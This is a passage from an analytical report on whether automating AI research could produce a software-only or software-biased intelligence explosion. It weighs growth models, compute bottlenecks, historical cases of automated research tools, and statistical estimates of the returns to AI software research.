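This is good evidence about medical research but fairly weak evidence about AI research, because AI research involves no tissue samples. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies that have unmatched data on how they do it. The figures on economic value are also inconclusive, because research could account for a small share of economic growth and still make AI improve very quickly. An AI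 company would also have reason to automate research if that would put it ahead of competitors.

Epoch AI concludes that a "software-only or software-biased singularity" is unlikely by default. It observes that experiment compute and AI software efficiency have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, and takes this as a sign that software progress needs experiments, although rising investment could have driven both. A need for experiments is a reason to doubt a software-only explosion, which would run on fixed chips, but not a software-biased one, in which the supply of chips accelerates. The case against a software-biased explosion rests on the claims that research will be automated late and that broader automation will contribute more.

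Broad automation may not produce an explosion either. *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth* (Growiec, 2025) models hardware and software as complements throughout the economy. Once AI can do all the thinking, compute becomes the scarce input, and the economy grows only as fast as it can add more of it. The growth rate is the share of output reinvested, multiplied by the output from each unit of capital, minus depreciation. If a society reinvests 30% of its output, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and 5% of the capital wears out annually, the economy grows 10% a year. That is several times faster than any rich country grows today, but the rate stays constant. In the model, growth becomes explosive only if technology also improves the hardware, as AI-designed chips would.

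### How to tell the cases apart

Faster progress alone does not show which kind of acceleration is under way. In the example where r was 0.8, software sped up for five years only because compute kept growing.

The most direct test would be a pause in the supply of chips, perhaps caused by a war, a trade restriction or a shortage of power. If software efficiency kept improving faster and faster on the same chips, that would be strong evidence for a software-only explosion. If the improvement faded, software had been relying on growth in compute. But in the first example, once software efficiency has settled at 1.9 doublings a year, stopping chip deliveries slows its growth by only 14% after three months and 40% after a year. Estimates of software efficiency differ so widely that a pause of a few months would probably be too short to distinguish these cases.

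Comparing companies or countries is more practical, but the results are harder to interpret. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If Chinese companies kept pace in software for years with far fewer chips, compute would seem less essential. But they could be copying methods that American companies needed huge clusters to find, so a researcher would have to check who discovered each method and how many chips they used.

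Research budgets could provide further evidence. Growiec points out that when inputs are complements, income goes disproportionately to the scarce one. If experiments become the bottleneck as AI labour grows abundant, companies should spend a rising share of their research budgets on experiment compute rather than on running AI researchers. A fall in that share would suggest that AI labour is replacing experiments. Companies don't publish this breakdown, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending for AI systems that do research.

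Chip supply is easier to observe. In a software-biased explosion, annual growth in new computing capacity would have to rise above the recent 2.5-fold and keep rising, and the time from chip design to delivery would probably shrink. Greenblatt and Mallen point out that expanding chip production more than tenfold would require new factories and deep ties to the rest of the economy, including suppliers such as ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Many people outside the AI companies would know something unusual was happening. A software-only explosion could take place in a few existing data centres, and the company's own staff would be the first to notice.

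## The historical record: research tools automated before AI

Machines have been taking over research work for at least seventy years. Compilers write machine code that programmers once wrote by hand, design software lays out computer chips, and robots test chemicals that technicians used to test one at a time. None of this set off an intelligence explosion, and sceptics take that as a reason to doubt that AI will.

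*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when AI help with programming mostly meant GitHub Copilot, points to chip design. Designers rely on software that needs a lot of computing power, and better chips run that software better, but chips never started to improve uncontrollably. To explain why, the essay imagines a factory that spends $10 million a year on production and pays $5 million for research that makes it 3% more efficient. That saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. Research does produce profits that can fund more research, but they are too small to make the process speed up.

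People in the field also disagree about how AI compares with earlier tools. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI research tools as a mundane change, like modern programming languages replacing machine code or spreadsheets replacing paper, while others see the start of a feedback loop. New data may not resolve this, because the two camps make different assumptions about how AI research works.

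### Programming

Until the 1950s, programmers wrote in machine code or something close to it. Compilers then let them write in languages closer to algebra or English, and translated the result into machine code. Programmers still had to decide what a program should do, design it, and find out why it didn't work.

Good figures for the labour that compilers saved are hard to find, but Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the American software industry as a whole, machines took over about 3.2% of the remaining human tasks each year between 1987 and 2017. That adds up to roughly 60% of the tasks people did at the start. Total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rose by 1.8% a year, or about 70% over the period.

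The official category also includes other kinds of publishing, and productivity statistics may leave out much of the improvement in what programs can do. But these errors would have to be very large to hide runaway growth.

### Chip design

The chip industry kept better records. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a long-running industry forecast, tracked how many logic gates, the small switching circuits that make up a chip, one designer could complete in a year. ITRS's *Design* (2011) puts the figure at 4,000 in 1990 and 1.2 million in 2011, a 300-fold gain. In 1993, design teams began running the software that places blocks of circuitry and routes the wires between them, which chip manufacturers had previously run. By 2001, a single set of tools could turn a description of a chip's behaviour into a finished layout, and tools for checking designs followed in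 2003.

Automation was only part of this. In the roadmap's figures, reusing blocks from earlier chips accounts for a factor of about 18, and everything else for about 16. Productivity is also hard to measure. A Japanese estimate for 1999 was six times the roadmap's.

A typical 2011 chip for a portable device had 48.9 million gates, and designing its hardware cost $25.7 million. ITRS calculates that the design would have cost about $7.7 billion without the innovations since 1993. That figure is 300 times as high because the calculation assumes that designers would still have worked at their 1990 pace, so it isn't separate evidence of a saving. Companies would have designed simpler chips rather than pay that much.

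In practice, companies designed bigger chips. ITRS's *Design* (2001) estimated the cost of designing that year's example, a chip for a handheld organiser, at about $15 million. The 2011 chip was a different product and the figures aren't adjusted for inflation, but design clearly hadn't become 300 times cheaper. ITRS still called the cost of design the greatest threat to further progress. The number of transistors that factories could put on a chip was growing faster than designers' ability to use them. Verification, or checking that a design does what it should, had become a bottleneck of "crisis proportions".

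Transistor density in finished chips even fell behind what manufacturing allowed, although the design tools were still improving. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (Kahng, Lee and Li, 2016) reports that each new manufacturing process offered twice the transistor density, but that leading products had achieved only 1.6 times per process since 2007. On three small test circuits, layouts from the 2010 version of a leading program used 13% more wire and 9% more power than those from the 2015 version.

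Chip design software is probably the best historical case for the sceptics. The tools ran on chips that earlier tools had helped to design, and designers became far more productive, yet chips improved no faster. But this feedback loop had large gaps, because people still did much of the design and checking, and better layout software did little to solve the physical problems of making smaller transistors.

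### Drug screening and gene sequencing

The savings in biology were even larger. *When Quality Beats Quantity*, a paper on drug discovery, quotes a 2012 review of progress in the field's tools. Combinatorial chemistry, which makes many related molecules from a shared set of parts, let a chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many drug-like compounds a year by the end of the 1990s. Automated screening had cut the cost of testing compounds against a protein tenfold since the mid-1990s. Working out a protein's structure from X-ray images took less than a thousandth of the labour it had taken fifty years earlier.

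Sequencing changed even more. The first human genome took over ten years and cost $3 billion, according to *Managing risks in drug discovery*. Later ones took a few days and cost about $1,000, three million times less.

Yet *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* reports that the number of new drugs each year stayed roughly flat from the 1950s to the 2010s, while costs grew steadily. The number of new drugs per billion dollars spent halved about every nine years, a decline Thorstad uses as an example of ideas getting harder to find. *Precision Medicine Through Network Language* puts the total fall between 1950 and 2010 at about 80-fold.

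Human trials come late in drug development, and only about one in ten drugs that enter them wins approval. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about 75% of the cost of developing a drug to failures. If a machine found ten times as many candidates of the same quality, the company would have to pay for ten times as many trials to test them all. Raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would halve the number of trials needed for each approval, even without any extra candidates.

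The new tools may even have done some harm. The paper on psychiatric drugs suggests that one major cause of the decline may be the switch from slower work, such as animal studies, to high-throughput screening. If so, companies switched to research that machines could do quickly but that was worse at finding drugs. The paper also cites stricter regulators and companies' habit of adding staff and complexity as causes.

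*Cancer medicines* says that, from the 1990s, targeted cancer drugs dramatically reversed the decline. That is hard to reconcile with other papers, which trace the decline through to 2010. The claim may be more about revenue than the number of drugs, since a few very successful products earn much of the industry's profit.

AI research has no clinical trials and no regulator that must approve each new algorithm, and a training run takes months rather than a decade. The drug case is therefore a poor guide to the speed of AI research, but a better guide to what happens when ideas become very easy to produce and the final test stays expensive. AI companies would face that situation if useful experiments always needed a lot of computing power.

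### Hanson's imaginary toolmaker

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson used the history of tools to argue against a sudden take-off in AI. He and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later published their exchange of blog posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson notes that people use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a loop. If the loop is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while. Hanson calls this a storm of mutual improvement. He says that these storms usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

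He then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist pitched by a company called UberTool, which says it has found a set of tools that are extremely good at improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements secret and continue making them until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince the investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

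The closest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could make people better at thinking, including at building better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience of a thousand the computer mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. These conditions were close to ideal for UberTool's plan, since Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of the century years before most people and had a skilled team to develop it. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argues that this is because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

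Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools sped up only the visible part of the work. Cutting and pasting text is easier than retyping it, but most of the effort of writing goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the work tenfold, a gain he expected to be 20% would be 2%. Engelbart's team also relied on the outside world for most of its progress. In Yudkowsky's example, a company that makes 1% of the progress it uses can become 50% more productive and gain only 0.5% overall.

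Yudkowsky also describes an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own source code. It might make itself 50% faster, but only once, because a faster compiler is no better at finding further improvements. He thinks it would be "a different story" if UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work.

That explains why Engelbart is a weak precedent, but it doesn't show that a loop that includes a mind would keep going. The compiler example gives sceptics some support. The machine does the whole job, yet the process stops after one round because there are no more improvements to find. A company could fully automate AI research and still run out of improvements, though at a much higher level.

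Hanson mainly argued against the idea that a small group could outpace the rest of the world, which is a stronger claim than that AI progress would accelerate. His point about thousands of small insights is also weaker when applied to a company that can run millions of capable AI researchers, since those researchers might produce many of the insights themselves. They would find it harder to replace what tool builders learn from a large number of users.

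### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Across many industries, products and firms, they find that the number of researchers has risen substantially while their productivity has fallen sharply. Sustaining Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

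These findings help sceptics less than they seem to. An explosion depends on how fast research gets harder compared with how fast the technology improves, and chips improved far more than research effort grew, even though ideas became much harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short response to an earlier version of the paper, counts 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise in researchers is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 25 by 4.2 gives about 6 for r, the returns to research, which is close to the 5 that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill used for chip technology.

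This estimate counts only people. Better design software and faster computers also contributed, so total research effort rose by more than the number of researchers did. If tools made each researcher ten times as productive, total effort rose about 180-fold and the estimate of r falls to about 3.3. Estimates that leave out past automation therefore overstate the returns to research.

Equitable Growth also objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did, and it doesn't seem surprising that it takes 25 times as many researchers (the figure at the time). That is a reasonable objection to treating exponential growth as normal. It matters less for the feedback loop, where percentage gains are the right measure because doubling the efficiency of software doubles the number of AI researchers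 a company can run, however efficient the software was before.

### What past automation did for growth

According to Jones and Tonetti, replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to economic growth at first, because firms make the switch when the two cost the same. The growth comes later, as the machine improves much faster than the worker. They estimate that in American private business, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

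For their second answer, they suppose that machines improved as they really did but took over no more tasks after 1950. Productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would then have been at least 87% lower. The figures for individual industries are smaller, partly because most of them start in 1987.

| Sector | Period | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Productivity growth a year | Minimum share of growth lost if automation had stopped at the start |
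|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 12.8% | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 57% |
| Retail | 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 50% |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 50% |

These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti had it list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point advantage of machines falls to 0.1 points, and the case that automation drove most growth largely disappears. Lowering σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the 87% to 57%. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February conversation with Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's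 share of past growth at "around half". Jones and Tonetti warn in their March draft that its numbers may still change.

The low value of σ reflects their view that tasks are weak links, so output depends on whichever task is scarcest. One piece of evidence is that computers' share of private business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share would probably have grown.

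Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future under three assumptions: people always keep 3% of tasks, machines eventually take over every task, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If automation continues at its past pace across private business, the three paths look the same for 75 years, so an economist in this model could not tell from decades of automation which path the economy was on. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task and falls to a low rate if people keep 3%.

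The past also leaves the strength of the loop uncertain. Their measure of it, Φ, works much like r, in that growth explodes if it stays above 1. Φ is 0.95 in data from private business and 2.06 in data from the computer industry. By their paper's shortcut formula, private business would cross the threshold if machines took over 1.8% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7%, but no estimate of past automation is close to that precise.

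Critics mostly object to the assumed speed of automation. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario the piece attributes to Jones, because it predicts earlier automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. The review *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's paper with the network model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Past rates of automation can't settle the dispute if AI turns out to be much faster than earlier machines.

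### How much the missing explosion should count

The absence of an explosion so far is evidence against a future one only to the extent that people should have expected one by now. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster compares how likely the historical record would be if a software-only explosion is possible after full automation with how likely it would be if it isn't.

Under a task model, the historical record is likely whether or not AI would cause a software-only intelligence explosion, because earlier tools always left some essential tasks to people. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, makes a similar point about the whole economy, where such a model can reconcile rising automation with steady growth.

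The percentages below are illustrative. They are based on a 95% chance of seeing no past explosion if one is impossible, rather than 100%, because people might have mistaken a brief boom for an explosion.

| Chance of no past explosion if one is possible | Belief after starting at 50% | Belief after starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 46% | 9% |
| 30% | 24% | 3% |
| 11% | 10% | 1% |

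A forecaster who accepts the task model might choose 80%, and the record would then hardly change their mind. Choosing 30% means believing that if AI could set off an explosion, earlier tools would probably have set one off too. Someone might choose 30% if they are very impressed by the 300-fold gain in chip design and think a strong feedback loop should be visible even with people in it. To go from 50% to 10% on this evidence alone, a forecaster would have to think earlier tools had about an 89% chance of causing an explosion if one was possible at all, which seems very hard to defend for compilers and laboratory robots.

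The waves of automation aren't independent cases, so counting each one separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If compilers failed to start an explosion because people still had to design the programs, and chip-design software failed because people still had to check the designs, the second case mostly repeats the first. Ten failures with the same cause are not much more informative than one. If each failure had a probability of 80% under one hypothesis and 95% under the other, ten independent failures would lower a 50% belief in the first hypothesis to about 15%, but these ten should lower it by less. The same objection applies to the 8% that Laplace's rule gives after ten waves.

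### Steady growth and earlier accelerations

Automation may be the reason growth stayed steady. Research kept getting harder, and the number of researchers could not rise 18-fold everywhere. At 1990 productivity, the 2011 chip in the roadmap would have taken about 12,000 designer-years instead of about 41. Without better tools, chips would surely have improved more slowly. Automation could therefore have contributed a lot even where a graph shows only steady progress.

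Sceptics can accept this and still argue that AI might be needed just to keep up, as the 300-fold improvement in designers' productivity was. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* considers this possibility and compares it to extreme ultraviolet lithography, a very advanced way of printing chips that helped to continue Moore's law without speeding it up. The outcome depends on how much research labour AI adds and how quickly, and a company that could run millions of AI researchers would add it far faster than the chip industry ever did.

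Growth has also accelerated before. Hanson's examples are farming, which displaced hunting, and industry, which displaced farming, so it is hard to argue that no feedback loop has ever sped up growth for long. But he counts at most three such changes among all the episodes of mutual improvement in history, so someone who starts from his list would still give any particular loop poor odds. Those accelerations also relied on more people, more cultivated land and more machines, which makes them better precedents for an acceleration in which computing power also grows than for one that runs on software with a fixed stock of chips.

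### Whether machines will take over the whole job

The historical record is more useful for predicting whether full automation will arrive. When a tool took over one part of research, the rest usually still needed people. Computers invert matrices very quickly, as Jones points out, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some jobs outside research, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building, will probably stay with people for at least several decades. If AI research also has a few tasks that machines can't do, AI will be another research tool, and the past will be a good guide to its effects.

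Automation can also create new work, as spreadsheets and computers did with data entry and computer repair. Jones and Tonetti leave this out by assuming a fixed list of tasks and treating inventions as new ways of doing them, which keeps the model simple but may make full automation look easier to reach. In AI research, the new work might be checking the output of millions of automated researchers. People would have to do this unless the company trusted other AI systems to do it.

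There is good reason to think AI may be different. Compilers improved without ever designing programs, but AI coding tools have taken on steadily larger parts of programmers' work since 2025. If this continues, people could be left with fewer and fewer tasks until none are essential. Nobody can check this against history, because no earlier research tool could learn new kinds of work in this way.

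The record can therefore lower a forecast in two ways. Suppose, again for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 50% chance of full automation within ten years and, if that happens, a 50% chance of a software-only explosion. The overall chance is then 25%. If the record lowers the first figure to 35% and the second to 46%, the overall chance falls to about 16%, mostly because full automation is judged less likely.

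## Statistical estimates of the feedback loop

Researchers have also tried to estimate r, the returns to software research, from data on AI itself. They use the same method as for Moore's law, dividing the number of doublings in software by the number of doublings in research effort.

Effort is hard to measure, so Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, used the number of academic papers as a stand-in. For language models, they compared growth in the number of papers on natural language processing and deep learning with existing estimates of software progress. This gave an r of 1.89, and the same method gave 1.26 for computer vision. Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho had earlier estimated 0.83 for computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods. Whitfill and Wu describe that survey's evidence on whether returns are high enough for an explosion as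 imperfect and mixed.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using data on OpenAI. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Growth in staff alone would give an r of 1.3. But more compute allows more experiments, so Ho and Whitfill counted both inputs, giving compute a weight of two-thirds because it accounts for roughly that share of research spending. The combined input grew 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of 0.96.

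| Who and when | Field and measure of effort | r | Range or main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | One narrow field |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | Wide, overlapping the other fields |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models, papers | 1.89 | Wide, overlapping the other fields |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models, OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.93–0.99 from the weight on compute alone |
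| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1 partly because they cover different fields. But the estimates of 1.89 and 0.96 are both for language models, so the choice of what to count as effort matters at least as much.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 comes mostly from adjustments, several of which Davidson explained in early 2025. He started from an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it, because efficient training makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper. Accounting for improvements made after the main training raised it to about 4. Later deductions, mostly for the effects of fixed compute, lowered it to 3, then 1.7, and finally 1.2. The doubling was a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human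 productivity, which suggested 2.5. With everything else unchanged, a multiplier of 1.7 would give a final figure of 1.0, and 2.5 would give 1.5.

### What the proxies miss

Ho and Whitfill point out that paper counts, which they use in their own estimates, are a poor measure of research effort. Much of AI research consists of people training models, and a count of papers doesn't include those people directly. Ideas also cross between fields, so a count of language papers leaves out relevant work. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, and these owe a lot to work in computer vision.

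The OpenAI figures have the same problem, since they cover the company's own staff and computing budget but not the academic research it builds on. This probably makes the estimate of r too low. Staff and compute have likely grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so a broader measure of effort would show slower growth for the same progress. If effort across the whole field grew 2.5-fold a year, for example, r would be 1.2 instead of 0.96. Adding every computer vision paper would not fix the count for language models, though, because many of those papers have nothing to do with language.

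Measures of progress are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that progress was steady, although reasoning models may have sped it up. Cunningham and colleagues list several published rates, which differ in what they count. If research effort tripled each year, as they assume, r ranges from well below 1 to well above 1 depending on which rate is used.

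| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining (the main first stage of training), small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages | 2.1 |

The flaw that most weakens predictions of a software-only explosion is the estimates' treatment of compute, which grew every year in the past. As in the growth models above, if the stock of chips is fixed, r must be multiplied by labour's weight in research, even if σ between labour and compute is as high as 1. Ho and Whitfill put that weight at about a third, which lowers the estimates of r from 1.89 to 0.63, from 1.26 to 0.42 and from 0.96 to 0.32, all too low for acceleration.

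They also doubt that the basic growth model works this far outside its original range. Economists designed it for economies in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply both many times over. The model sets no firm limit on parallel work, so in the model a large enough workforce could produce unlimited progress almost at once. In reality, even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

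Ho and Whitfill, like Tadepalli, also object that the model counts copies of AI researchers but doesn't account for how capable each one is. Correcting this could raise or lower the estimate, because extra intelligence may be worth much more than extra copies, but intelligence may also have grown more slowly than efficiency. Ho and Whitfill think new experiments would now be more useful than further statistical analysis of the same data.

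### Greenblatt's estimate and its correction

Greenblatt gave a rough calculation alongside his 50% estimate that an explosion is feasible. He estimated that algorithms had recently been improving three- to fourfold a year, while hardware was growing fourfold. He thought the quality-adjusted workforce was doubling each year, but counted this as only a 1.6-fold increase in labour because people working in parallel get in each other's way.

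He weighed labour against hardware using guesses and some poll questions, and estimated that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. That implies an exponent of 0.4 on compute, which leaves 0.6 for labour. He then calculated that doubling labour would multiply algorithmic progress by 2.3, more than the doubling he thought an explosion needed.

A reader found a mistake in Greenblatt's formula, and he agreed. He had compared the multiples by which software and inputs grew in a year, so his answer depended on the length of time he chose. Comparing growth rates avoids this. With his figures, total effort grows 2.3-fold a year and software improves 3.5-fold, which gives an r of 1.5. Multiplying by the labour exponent of 0.6, to allow for fixed compute, reduces this to 0.9. The adjusted value is 0.8 if software improves threefold a year and just under 1 if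 it improves fourfold.

The corrected estimate of 0.9 falls slightly short of an explosion, but Greenblatt had also assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency only about doubles the supply of AI labour. After reading Davidson's argument about capability, he thought it was closer to quadrupling the supply, which raises the estimate to 1.8.

The labour exponent matters about as much. If Greenblatt had used Ho and Whitfill's exponent of one-third, he would have got about 0.4 before the capability adjustment and 0.8 after. He based his exponent of 0.6 on opinions about how researchers would cope with less compute, while Ho and Whitfill based theirs on what companies spend. Neither estimate measures what happens when labour becomes extremely abundant.

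### Substitution between labour and compute at four companies

Both calculations assume that σ is 1. In July 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data cover 2014 to 2024, but only DeepMind's begin in 2014.

Their method relies on companies choosing the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want to do. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company should use more compute per employee, and how much more depends on σ. Suppose compute halves in price while wages stay the same. If σ is 1, the company doubles its compute per employee, so compute's share of the research budget doesn't change. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much and the share rises. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much and the share falls. In symbols,

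ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of the line relating compute per employee to relative prices is therefore an estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems did no research labour of their own before 2025, which they consider safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies increased their compute per employee by more than enough to offset the fall in price. This implies a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

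The other version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs. Each experiment costs the price of compute multiplied by the size of the run. If compute falls to a tenth of its price while the largest runs grow a hundredfold, an experiment costs ten times as much. In the companies' data, these experiments became more expensive relative to staff. In this version, a budget shift towards compute means that companies spent a larger share on an input whose price was rising, as they would if staff couldn't replace it. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10.

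| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Fell | Rose |
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error allowing for doubtful data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Rough 95% interval, using the larger error | 1.3 to 3.9 | Below 0.7 |
| Labour and compute are | Substitutes | Complements |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing to software progress.

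The two estimates conflict almost entirely because they make different assumptions about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. More data of the same kind would not resolve this. In a version posted for discussion, Whitfill and Wu said that they would choose the near-frontier version if they had to. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. They called this argument "far from airtight", because an extra control can make an estimate worse if both versions are wrong.

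Davidson's view that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1 also conflicts with both intervals, because that range falls in the gap between them. It could still be right, since the standard errors don't account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

#### Weaknesses in the data

The estimates use only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company used each year.

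The weakest figure is the one for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could distort both results if the true ratio changed.

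The assumption that research compute is a fixed share of training compute could weaken the near-frontier version most. If the share is always a third, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Training compute then appears on both sides of their equation and largely cancels out. The estimate is left resting on the finding that, for a given amount of training compute, a company's headcount barely responded to relative prices. That seems like weak evidence that experiments are irreplaceable, although Whitfill and Wu got similar results when they calculated research compute in other ways.

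Companies also may not buy the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. One commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, but doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. In the simplest model, where σ is 1 and markets are perfectly competitive, the company would then spend more on researchers than on compute. By the commenter's figures, its actual spending differed from this prediction by a factor of about nine. This may be because companies can't hire many more excellent researchers at the going wage. If so, spending shares and price responses wouldn't show how useful abundant AI labour would be.

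Even a low σ would not rule out a software-only intelligence explosion. Like Davidson, Whitfill and Wu argue that better algorithms could remove the ceiling by reducing the compute each experiment needs, but they accept this only for the version of their model that uses raw compute. The bottleneck would then be whichever improved more slowly, AI labour or experiments.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

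Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each extra point has taken roughly 15% more effective compute, so making software about 15% more efficient can add a point without more hardware. If r is 1, that efficiency gain takes about 15% more research effort, so the loop sustains itself if an extra ECI point makes AI useful enough to raise research effort by at least 15%.

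To estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model gave engineers no clear benefit. For the newer one, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. By this calculation, the loop would have to be a little under twice as strong to sustain itself.

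In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) puts the shortfall at roughly 5 to 10 times. He expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, but sees no sign of a sudden explosion. He credits his graph of the loop's strength to a paper from the Elasticity Institute, almost certainly the one by Cunningham and colleagues, who all belong to the institute.

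A second method in Cunningham and colleagues' paper can reproduce Naam's range. It estimates how much research effort responds to AI capability by multiplying two numbers: the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, and the value of making those researchers more capable compared with running more of them. Cunningham and colleagues put the second number at 0.15 to 0.3 but found no data on the first. If the first is 10%, an ECI point raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%, and the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. This match shows where such a large gap can come from, though it doesn't prove that Naam used the same inputs.

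| Basis for the gain in research effort | Gain per ECI point | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey, fourfold gain over 16 points | 9% | 1.8 |
| METR survey of technical workers, twofold gain over 16 points | 4% | 3.6 |
| The same survey, 1.4-fold gain over 16 points | 2% | 7.3 |
| Spending shares, a third of the budget on AI researchers | 5–10% | 1.5–3 |
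| Spending shares, a tenth of the budget on AI researchers | 1.5–3% | 5–10 |

All of these rows use an r of 1, so Naam can be pessimistic without assuming lower returns to research than other people estimate. The gap comes from how much today's AI adds to research effort. The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it applies only to labour, which is one part of research. If labour has a weight of one-third and compute the rest, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger, which is also within Naam's range.

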